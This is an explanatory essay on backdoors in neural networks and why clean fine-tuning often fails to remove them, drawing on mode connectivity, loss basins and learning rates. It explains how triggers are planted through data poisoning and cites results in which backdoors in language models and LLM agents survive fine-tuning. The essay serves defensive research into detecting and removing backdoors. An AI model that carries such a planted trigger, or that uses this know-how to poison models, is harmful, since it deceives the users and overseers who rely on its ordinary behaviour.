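# Loss basins, mode connectivity and why fine-tuning may fail to remove a backdoor

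## Backdoors, fine-tuning and paths between models

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a small patch on an image, a phrase in a text or some other condition the attacker chooses. Without it, the network behaves normally. People who suspect a backdoor often try to remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on data they trust, but quite often the backdoor remains. One explanation is geometric. Every setting of a network's weights is a point in a very large space, and on this view fine-tuning moves the network only a short way through that space, within a region where all the solutions it can reach also have the backdoor.

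### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard recipe for planting a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digit images are always dark. They put the trigger on copies of a random share of the training images, gave the copies the attacker's chosen labels, and trained the network on the original images and the copies together. This method, called data poisoning, doesn't change the network's architecture. The trigger is easy for a network to detect, and Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the trained networks that served only to recognise it.

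Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Careful evaluators exclude images whose true class is already the attacker's target from the ASR, because a model without a backdoor would give the same answer. In one of the MNIST attacks, the attacker wanted every triggered digit to be classified as the next digit up. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for an honestly trained one, so a buyer who tested it on clean images would have no reason to reject it. It missed the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images, which puts the ASR above 99%.

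Accuracy and ASR depend only on which label the model picks for each input. Training uses a smoother measure, the loss, which for classifiers is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label, averaged over the data. A model that gives the label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 41% has a loss of about 0.9. The clean loss is the loss on clean data (correctly labelled examples without the trigger). The backdoor loss is the loss on triggered inputs scored against the attacker's label, so a low backdoor loss means the backdoor works.

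### The puzzle of the surviving backdoor

In most of this research, the defender has the suspect model and a small amount of clean data, but doesn't have the poisoned images or know the trigger. Fine-tuning requires only the model and the clean data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, lists fine-tuning among the standard repairs for a model that has already finished training.

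Gu and colleagues had already found that a backdoor can survive retraining. They retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs on Swedish ones. It then scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. But they retrained only the final, fully connected layers and left the earlier layers unchanged, including the neurons that responded to the trigger, so the backdoor's survival is unsurprising. Results are much more mixed for ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

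Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, give figures for two cases. One was a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the other a ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. (VGG and ResNet are two families of image classifier.) They put a patch at the bottom right of 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as a single target class. The backdoored models then followed the trigger at least 98% of the time. After fine-tuning on clean images, the results were these:

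| Clean images used | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | SVHN, clean accuracy | SVHN, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 84% | 1.5% | 96% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.9% | 94% | 7% |
| 500 | 78% | 0.5% | 91% | 29% |
| 250 | 74% | 1.9% | 89% | 63% |
| 50 | 46% | 2.8% | 76% | 60% |

An ASR of 2% or 3% is effectively zero here. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the same clean images, without the trigger, and ordinary mistakes led these networks to give the attacker's answer on 0.3% to 5% of triggered images. So fine-tuning removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor at every sample size, although with 50 images it also ruined the model. On SVHN, a defender with 250 images would have ended up with a model that seemed fine, at 89% clean accuracy, but still gave the attacker's answer on 63% of triggered images. The two cases use different networks as well as different data, so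 the table doesn't show which of these explains the different results. The SVHN results are also noisy, and more data did not always help.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor in one setup and fail in another, even when the attack and dataset are the same. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor in two software setups and counted a backdoor as cleared if the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less. In the BackdoorBench setup, fine-tuning cleared 11 of 11 models and left an average ASR of 1.5%. In their own setup, which used a slightly different ResNet and poisoned 5% of the images instead of 10%, it cleared 1 of 8 models and left an average ASR of 37%. Xu and colleagues don't compare the two levels directly because too much differs between the setups, but results this far apart are a reason to avoid claiming that fine-tuning works or fails in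 general.

Fine-tuning has similarly varied effects on backdoors in other kinds of model, so an explanation of why some survive must also allow for those that don't. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), 17 backdoored text models still had an average ASR of 99% after one pass over clean data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports backdoors in language-model agents that kept an ASR above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean samples. But *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, triggered by a particular speaker's voice, whose ASR fell to 2.3% or less after clean fine-tuning. In a multimodal setup in the same work, fine-tuning only lowered the ASR from 46.5% to 32.5%.

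### Weight space and the paths through it

A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, called its weight space. Training moves this point step by step towards lower loss. If we treat the loss on a dataset as height, weight space becomes a landscape where good models lie in the low places, and we can ask how the height changes between two of them.

The simplest way to find out is linear interpolation. Take two networks of the same architecture, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and mix them:

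θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

Each value of t from 0 to 1 gives a complete network on the straight line between the two models. If a weight is 2.0 in the first network and 4.0 in the second, it is 2.5 at t = 0.25. We can measure the loss of each network without further training.

When the two networks come from separate training runs, the line between them usually passes through weights that perform very badly. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, interpolated between two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a test error of 90% in the middle, the same as random guessing with ten classes. Such results had supported an older view that each solution lies in its own isolated low-loss region.

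Garipov and colleagues showed that the picture was wrong, because a path with a bend in it could go round the high ground. One of the paths they used was the quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ₂.

The ends θ₁ and θ₂ stay fixed, and training changes only the third point, θ_m, which has one entry per network weight. Each training step draws a random t, builds the network φ(t), measures its loss on a batch of data, and adjusts θ_m to reduce that loss. After many steps, the average loss along the curve is low. The curve bends towards θ_m without passing through it, and its midpoint is a mixture of one quarter of each end and one half of θ_m. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the curve.

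Models along such a curve differ in their predictions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end and a point 40% of the way along, and this did as well as averaging the predictions of the two independently trained ends. More than one such path can join the same two ends. Garipov and colleagues trained two bent paths between the same ends from different random seeds, and the bends were 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the ends.

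Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently made the same discovery at almost the same time. They used a method from molecular physics that places a chain of points along the straight line between two solutions, moves each point downhill at right angles to the chain, and adds more points wherever the loss is still high. Between solutions from different random starts, they found paths along which training loss stayed almost flat and test error rose only slightly. They concluded that the solutions are best seen as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss". In this literature, a mode is a solution that training has settled on, and mode connectivity means that a low-loss path exists between two modes.

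### What counts as a barrier

Low-loss curves between trained models are so common that we learn little about a particular pair by finding one. The straight line between two models is more informative because, unlike such a curve, it has not been trained to keep the loss low. A loss barrier is a rise in loss along a path above the level expected from its two ends, but researchers define that level in different ways.

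The barrier is commonly defined as the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds the straight-line average of the losses at its two ends, (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂), where L is the loss and t goes from 0 to 1 along the path. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses this definition and notes that the excess is typically largest at the midpoint. Another definition counts only the rise above the higher of the two end losses. Draxler and colleagues come close to this second definition, since they judge a path by its highest loss.

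Suppose the two ends of the line have losses of 0.10 and 0.14, and the loss peaks at 0.90 at the midpoint. The barrier is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 measured from the average of the ends, or 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76 measured from the higher end. The barrier is large by either measure, and the two differ little because the ends have similar losses.

The choice of barrier formula matters a good deal when the two ends have different losses, as they do on triggered images if only one of the models has a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.02 at the backdoored end, 6.0 at the clean end and 4.0 halfway. There is then a barrier of 0.99 relative to the average of the two ends, 3.01, but none relative to the higher end. A third formula subtracts the mean of the two ends from the highest loss anywhere on the path. It would give a barrier of at least 2.99 even if the loss changed at a constant rate from one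 end to the other. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses this third formula, and for this reason restricts its definition to ends of roughly equal loss.

Two trained models have linear mode connectivity on a dataset if the loss on that dataset has no barrier along the straight line between them. The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which measured error instead of loss and allowed a rise of up to two percentage points for noise. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, finished training each copy with the data in a different random order, and interpolated between the results at 30 evenly spaced points. When the copies split at the very start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of guessing in every network but the smallest.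 The barrier disappeared when they split later, after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. To check that this wasn't just because the later copies had less time to drift apart, they trained CIFAR-10 copies for a full-length run after the split, and the result did not change.

Fine-tuning resembles splitting a training run very late, except that the data may be new. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained network and found no barrier between them. Networks that they trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

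### Reordered neurons

Some barriers exist only because of the order in which a network's neurons are listed. This order is arbitrary within a layer, so swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which passes on its weighted input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are also 1 and −1, the network outputs x. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still x. The average of the two networks has all its weights at zero and outputs zero for every input, so there is a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55109 possible orderings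 for a ResNet50.

Separately trained networks may be far apart only because their neurons are in different orders. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) recounts a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions would fall into one common basin after a suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues built methods to find the reordering and completely removed the barrier between two ResNets on CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained on ImageNet. *REPAIR* (2022) also corrects the internal activations of the mixed network, which cut the barrier between two aligned ResNet50s from 76% to 20%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions, by means other than ordinary training, that no reordering can connect. A barrier between a backdoored network and a separately trained clean one is therefore weak evidence that they lie in different basins until someone has tried to align them. Fine-tuning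 largely avoids this problem because the fine-tuned model inherits the neuron order of the model it started from.

### A basin belongs to a dataset

A basin is a region of weight space where solutions have low loss and so do the straight lines between them. Neyshabur and colleagues complain that authors use the word loosely, and they give a formal definition. Under any definition, the loss is measured on a particular dataset. The same weights have a different loss on triggered images than on clean ones, so the basins are different too.

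The two models whose backdoor losses were 0.02 and 6.0 could easily have clean losses of 0.10 and 0.14, with 0.12 halfway between them. They would then share a basin on clean data. On triggered data, however, the second model's loss is high, and it gives the attacker's label a probability of only about 0.25%. The backdoor stops working somewhere on the line between the two models, but a defender who measures only clean loss along that line won't notice. Even two backdoored models may share a basin on clean data but not on triggered data, since the mixtures between them may fail to recognise the trigger. Zhao and colleagues use a similar effect when they repair models with trained curves.

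Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) built the experiments in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* around this dependence. They added an artificial cue to CIFAR-10 images, a box of three by three pixels whose position indicated the correct class, and trained some networks on images with the cue and others on images without it. They then joined the two sorts of network by straight lines and by trained curves, and tested each path on images with the cue, without it, with the box in a random place, and with the box kept but the picture behind it swapped. They could find curves along which the networks performed well on one of these versions, but none along which they performed well on all of them. They also point out that a trained curve itself depends on the data used to train it. The cue resembles a backdoor trigger in being a small patch that a network may rely on and that is absent from the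 clean data, but it points to the correct label and appears in a large share of the training images, whereas a trigger points to a wrong label and is rare.

The claim that fine-tuning "stays in the basin" is about clean loss, and whether the backdoor also survives is a separate question. There are three main views on this. The first is that fine-tuning is confined to the basin where it starts, and the backdoor persists because the solutions it can reach there also contain the backdoor. The second is that clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't push the weights away from the backdoor, even if nothing prevents them from moving away. The third is that the backdoor often works only in a narrow region of weight space, and fine-tuning does leave that region.

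## The view that fine-tuning stays in its starting basin and keeps the backdoor

This view holds that fine-tuning leaves a network in its starting basin and that the network then keeps relying on the same input features. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from Neyshabur and colleagues, and most of the evidence for the second comes from Lubana and colleagues. Both groups worked with image classifiers, and neither planted a backdoor.

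### Where fine-tuned networks end up

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on images that differ from ImageNet to varying degrees. They used photographs (the "real" domain), clip art and quick line drawings from DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles. They also used chest X-rays from CheXpert, in which the network had to recognise five conditions. For each task they took 50,000 training images, gave the network a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned all its layers. They repeated this from the same pretrained weights, and also trained networks of the same design entirely from random weights.

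They then mixed the weights of pairs of finished networks, taking points along the straight line between them, and tested the mixtures on held-out images from the target task. The fine-tuned copies had no barrier between them on photographs, drawings or X-rays, and some mixtures did slightly better than either original network. The networks trained from random weights had barriers between them, and starting from identical weights made these only slightly smaller. So a shared starting point prevents a barrier only if it is already a trained network.

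They also interpolated between copies fine-tuned on different styles of picture. For example, they mixed a copy fine-tuned on clip art with one fine-tuned on photographs and scored the mixtures on clip art. Performance rose in the middle instead of falling, and they concluded that the copies from all the DomainNet styles lie in one shared basin. This matters for backdoors because a defender's clean data often differ from the attacker's, and a moderate change of data apparently doesn't push a network out of the basin where it began.

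The distances between the networks are consistent with this view. Distance here means straight-line distance in weight space, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights.

| Target images | Two fine-tuned copies | Two networks from random weights | Pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
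| Line drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On photographs, the fine-tuned copies were about a quarter as far apart as the networks trained from random weights. They had also moved partly in the same direction. If two copies had each travelled 165 units at right angles, they would have ended up 233 units apart, not 193. But a short distance does not rule out a barrier. Networks trained from random weights on X-rays were only 255 units apart, not much more than the fine-tuned copies, yet there was a barrier between them.

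The evidence from the networks' internal features is more mixed. Neyshabur and colleagues compared these features layer by layer, using a similarity score that runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the first layer, the pretrained network and its X-ray copy scored 0.62, while a fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights scored 0.004. In the last group of layers, the pretrained network scored only 0.05 with its X-ray copy and 0.50 with its clip art copy. So fine-tuning can change the later layers a great deal without creating a barrier between the copies, and a backdoor that depends on those layers might change too.

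### A formal basin

Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a set S of weight settings with a nearly level floor and higher loss just outside. The set must be convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let ℓ be the loss and μ the average loss over points drawn uniformly from S. For two points w₁ and w₂ in S, start at w₁, go through w₂, and call the last point still inside the set f(w₁, w₂). This point is on the edge. S is then an (ε, δ)-basin if three conditions hold:

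1. E[ |ℓ(w) − μ| ] ≤ ε, for w drawn uniformly from S.
2. E[ ℓ(f(w₁, w₂) + ν) − μ ] ≥ 2ε, where ν is random noise with a typical length of δ, spread over all the weights.
3. E[ ℓ(κ) − μ ] ≥ 2ε, where κ lies beyond the edge point f(w₁, w₂) on the same straight line, at a random distance of typical size δ.

E is the average over the random draws. Condition 1 requires the floor to be level to within about ε. Conditions 2 and 3 require the loss to rise by at least 2ε on average after a step of about δ off the edge, whether the step goes in a random direction or straight on.

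With test error as the loss, the two copies fine-tuned on photographs shared a basin with ε = 0.0038, δ = 49.14 and μ = 0.2111. The error averaged 21.1% within the basin and typically varied by less than half a percentage point. A step of about 49 units past the edge raised the error by at least 0.76 points, which is a small increase, but the definition doesn't require a large one. Pairs of networks trained from random weights did not share a basin for any reasonable ε.

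Extending the line between the two copies in both directions showed that the copies are close to the edge of the low-loss region. This measurement covers only one line through a space with millions of dimensions, so it doesn't show how far the region extends in other directions, or whether a model without some unwanted behaviour lies in one of them.

### The missing line

None of these lines has the pretrained network at one end. Lubana and colleagues nonetheless cite the work as showing that a network before fine-tuning and the same network afterwards are linearly connected on the original pretraining data. This is a different claim, because two fine-tuned copies might both leave the starting basin and settle in the same neighbouring one, and the loss along the line between them would be just as flat. On DomainNet, the pretrained network could hardly have been a low-loss end anyway, because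 its new final layer was random and it would have been guessing among 345 classes.

For a backdoored model, the relevant line runs from the weights before fine-tuning to the weights after it. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) reports on such lines for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and then trained further at a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The training loss fell steadily along the line from the earlier network to the later one when the new rate was lower or moderately higher, but there was a noticeable barrier when it was much higher.

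Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, adapted ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of scene photographs, and again connected the fine-tuned copies only to each other. They found no significant barriers on training or test images, and named the shared region the pre-train basin. For text models, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) suggests that fine-tuning one pretrained model may lead to a small set of basins instead of one.

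These results make it likely that fine-tuning at an ordinary learning rate stays in the basin where it began, at least for image classifiers and for loss on clean images. A network near the bottom of a low-loss region gets only small corrections from new data, and a good solution to the new task is usually nearby.

### What it means to rely on a feature

For the basin to explain a surviving backdoor, the models inside it must also behave alike on triggered inputs. Lubana and colleagues approach this by defining a model's mechanism in terms of the input changes that leave its predictions unaffected. Suppose most photographs of aeroplanes show them against the sky. One network may recognise the plane's shape and another the blue behind it, and both will score well on ordinary photographs. If we replace the sky with a field, only the second network fails.

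To make this exact, they treat every image as the product of a list of independent factors z₁, z₂, …, z_m, such as shape and background. An intervention A_i changes factor i to some value α, leaves the other factors alone, and produces the corresponding new image. A network f with weights θ is invariant to the intervention if the change doesn't raise its loss on the dataset D:

L(f(D; θ)) = E_α[ L(f(D with factor i set to α; θ)) ].

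Here E_α is the average over the possible values of the factor. I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the network is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar when I(θ₁) = I(θ₂), even if they disagree on some images.

Whether two networks count as similar under this definition depends on which interventions we list. A backdoored network and a clean one could both be invariant to every change of shape, background and lighting that a tester thinks of, and they would then count as similar unless the list also included adding the trigger.

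Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if they can't be joined by a straight low-loss line, even after reordering their neurons. The explanation for surviving backdoors depends on the reverse, that networks joined by such a line are similar, which doesn't follow from the conjecture. An early workshop abstract of the work, *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, nevertheless made this inference, reporting that naive fine-tuning gives linearly connected solutions "and hence is unable to induce relevant invariances". The full paper makes the weaker claim that fine-tuning "can fail" to change a model's mechanisms.

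### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

The experiments address the reverse claim more directly than the conjecture does. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, some of which carried the small box whose position indicates the class, and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. Two other datasets contained similar cues. In a version of CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together encoded the class, and in Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 picture came with a picture of clothing whose type corresponded to its class.

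They scored each network on ordinary images ("no cue"), images with the cue, images with the box in a random position ("random cue") and images with a different picture behind the box ("random image"). The score counts answers that match the object, except on "random image" inputs, where it counts answers that match the box.

A network that does not use the box scores about the same on the first three and about 10%, which is chance, on the last. A network that uses only the box scores close to 100% with the cue and with a random image, and about 10% with a random cue.

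In one set of experiments they trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, a given share of which had the cue, and fine-tuned it on the remaining 2,500 without cues. They used a learning rate of 0.01, which they call medium, or 0.001, which they call small. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned networks:

| Share of training images with the cue | Fine-tuning rate | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random image |
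|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| 70% | 0.001 | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| No pretraining, clean images only | – | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

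The fine-tuned networks could recognise objects, but they still relied on the box whenever there was one. In the first row, the fine-tuned network scored 75.7% on ordinary images, compared with 47.5% for a network trained on the 2,500 clean images alone. But when the box was the only useful information in the image, the fine-tuned network still followed it 83.4% of the time. When the box and the object indicated different answers and the object's was correct, it got only 23.6% right.

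Results were similar on the other datasets. After medium-rate fine-tuning of a network trained with 60% cued images, the random-image score was 85.3% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, and 56.1% on Dominoes. Retraining only the final layer still left a score of 57.1% on CIFAR-10. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old network and the new one, lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 8.75%.

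A shortage of clean images can't be the whole explanation. In a separate set of experiments, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs (full passes through the data) on the original CIFAR-10 training set, without any cues. This time they measured test accuracy on all four kinds of image along the line from the network trained with cues to its fine-tuned copy. After fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates, there was no barrier on cued images, and the two networks responded similarly to the changed images. VGG-13 networks behaved like ResNet-18s. This is the best direct evidence for the view, because the fine-tuned network stayed connected to its starting point and still relied on the cues.

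### When the cue is all there is

The same experiments had two exceptions, where a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. In one, the cue was present in every training image and always correct, and fine-tuned networks lost their connection to the starting point even at small learning rates.

Lubana and colleagues explain this by what the network had already learned. If the box always gives the answer, the network doesn't need the object and becomes entirely invariant to the picture behind the box. It then has nothing to reuse on images without boxes, so its mechanism has to change. The table may show a weaker form of the same effect. At a rate of 0.01, the random-image score fell from 83.4% to 46.6% as the share of cued images rose from 60% to 90%, perhaps because networks that had seen fewer plain images had more left to learn from the clean images. There was no such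 trend at 0.001.

A backdoored network is very different from this exception. It already classifies clean images well when fine-tuning begins, so it has the features it needs for the clean data. If the explanation is right, it needs to change even less than the networks trained with 60% cued images.

### Large learning rates

The other exception was fine-tuning at a large learning rate. Lubana and colleagues then found loss barriers on the line between the starting and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned network was clearly invariant to the cue.

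A simple model shows why a large rate can carry a network out of a basin. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss in one direction is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature, which is high when the valley is narrow. The slope is λw, so a training step with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If ηλ is less than 2, the network gets closer to the bottom with every step. If ηλ is more than 2, each step lands higher on the opposite side than the last, and the network can't settle until it reaches a wider valley. The same learning rate may therefore be small for one network and large for another.

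Fine-tuning with a large learning rate can leave the basin, but Lubana and colleagues argue that it also badly distorts the features learned in pretraining, so that it needs about as much data as training from scratch. With only 2,500 clean images, large-rate fine-tuning made the network ignore the cue, but accuracy on ordinary images was often so poor that they omitted the figures. If the result was as bad as training from scratch, accuracy for a network trained with 60% cued images would have been about 28 percentage points lower (47.5% rather than 75.7%).

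Studies of networks without planted cues support the same view. Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1 failed to converge on X-rays and did much worse than 0.02 on line drawings, although networks trained from random weights on the DomainNet images did better at the higher rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate to collect several networks from one fine-tuning run. With high rates and long cycles, a barrier appeared between the first network and the fifth. Test accuracy fell most in the runs that left the basin, even though training accuracy held steady or rose, a sign of overfitting to the new data. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether a good network must stay in the pre-train basin or existing methods are just bad at exploring beyond it.

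The more defensible version of the view is that fine-tuning can leave its starting basin, but mostly doesn't at the learning rates people choose in order to preserve accuracy. Unwanted behaviors survive at those same rates.

### From cues to backdoors

Lubana and colleagues used cues that pointed to the true label, not backdoor triggers, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference that they didn't test.

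There are good reasons to think this view might hold. The random-image test is close to a measurement of ASR, since it counts how often the network classifies an unrelated picture by the small patch placed on it. In one respect, a backdoor should also be harder to remove than a cue. The trigger in a poisoned image nearly always conflicts with the object, so the attacker has trained the network to classify by the trigger rather than the object. The cued training images never showed a box that conflicted with the object.

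In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment partway between cues and backdoors. They put a yellow square on some dog pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, trained a ResNet-18 on the result, and fine-tuned it for various other tasks on images without the square. They then counted how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, this happened more often than in networks pretrained without the square, though the effect was smaller than when they retrained only the last layer. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but did not consistently do the same to the fine-tuned one.

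Salman and colleagues found the same thing without planting a pattern. ImageNet networks associate a yellow circle with tennis balls, and they were still sensitive to yellow circles after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone were not. These results show that sensitivity to an irrelevant feature can survive full fine-tuning, but they don't show that a basin preserves it, because nobody measured the loss between the networks. Full fine-tuning did remove the reliance on the yellow square when the researchers scattered the square at random over the fine-tuning images.

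*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports the result closest to the predicted pattern for real backdoors. For most attacks, though not for BadNets, the backdoor loss stays low all the way from the backdoored model to its fine-tuned copy. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning is unreliable when the attacker poisons 1% of the images or less. In such models, the internal features of triggered and clean images are tangled. Two methods that force a larger shift in the features lowered the average ASR by 78% and 36% compared with earlier fine-tuning. This fits the idea that ordinary fine-tuning stops too close to its starting point, although closeness in features is not the same as closeness in weight space.

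The learning rate matters for backdoors, much as it does for cues. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on clean versions of their original training data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001 the backdoor faded gradually, and at 0.1 it was gone within one epoch, though clean accuracy fell somewhat.

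However, removing the backdoor did much less damage in these experiments than the cue experiments would suggest. Sha and colleagues alternated between high and low learning rates, so that the high ones would remove the backdoor and the low ones would restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this cut the ASR of the Blended attack, which mixes the trigger into the whole image, from 99.7% to 8.2% and left clean accuracy at 93.7%. With only a tenth of the clean data, a peak rate of 0.1 left the ASR at 95.4%. Raising the peak to 0.3 removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. That drop of about four points is much smaller than the near-total loss of pretraining that Lubana and colleagues describe. Either these networks never left their basin, or leaving it does less damage than the cue experiments imply. We can't tell which, because Sha and colleagues didn't measure the loss along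 lines between their models.

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) report results that are harder to reconcile with this view. They start from a similar idea, that a backdoored network is stuck in a bad minimum and has to escape it. When they fine-tuned only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, it did seem stuck, and the ASR for four attacks stayed between 94% and 98%. But when they fine-tuned the whole network on about 1% of the training data, the ASR fell from 100% to between 3.8% and 4.9%, while clean accuracy fell by four to seven points. Their learning rate was 0.01, the same medium rate that left the box cue largely intact.

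The valley calculation may reconcile these results. Karim and colleagues measured a largest curvature of between 564 and 716 in the clean loss of the four backdoored networks. The highest learning rate at which plain gradient descent could settle in such a valley is 2 divided by the curvature, or about 0.003. A rate of 0.01 is roughly three times that, so these networks may well have left their starting valley, and their largest curvature after fine-tuning was below 5. This is only a rough estimate, since a real loss surface isn't a parabola and training uses small random batches. If it is right, it could still be true that a network keeps its backdoor while it stays in its starting valley, but ordinary fine-tuning would often move it out.

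Findings from other work on backdoored models differ on how often fine-tuning stays in its starting basin and keeps the backdoor. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) finds that conventionally trained backdoors tend not to keep a network in its starting basin during fine-tuning. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports error barriers between backdoored and purified models, which is consistent with the idea that a network must leave its basin to lose the backdoor.

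The learning-rate experiments also have a confounder. A higher rate moves the network further, but it may also change what the network relies on through some other process. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high rates reduce reliance on misleading cues across many datasets and models. They attribute much of this to confident mistakes on training examples where the cue and the label disagree. Clean fine-tuning data contain no triggers, and therefore no examples where the trigger and the label disagree, so this process can't explain how a high rate removes a backdoor. But the finding shows that a high rate can change what a network relies on for reasons unrelated to basins.

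The perfectly predictive cue is more informative here, because the barrier and the new mechanism appeared together even at a small learning rate. But both could have appeared because the old network was useless on the new data and had to change a great deal. A backdoored network doesn't have that problem, and its backdoor might survive because the clean data do little to disturb it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), for example, explains survival in language-model agents by how strong the backdoor is initially and whether training on clean data weakens it, without mentioning basins.

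## The view that clean data give no push away from the backdoor

A backdoor might survive fine-tuning even if no loss barrier prevented its removal. A weight that matters only when the trigger is present has no effect on the clean loss, so training on clean data doesn't change it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gave an early version of this argument, that clean data don't activate the neurons that encode the backdoor, so the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights is close to zero and fine-tuning barely changes those weights. *BAN* (2024) also attributes the failure of clean fine-tuning to its not activating the backdoor.

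### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights. Weight a handles normal inputs, and weight b affects the output only when the trigger is present. The clean loss is (a − 1)², and the model follows the trigger as long as b is above 0.7. The attacker delivers the model with a = 1.2 and b = 1.

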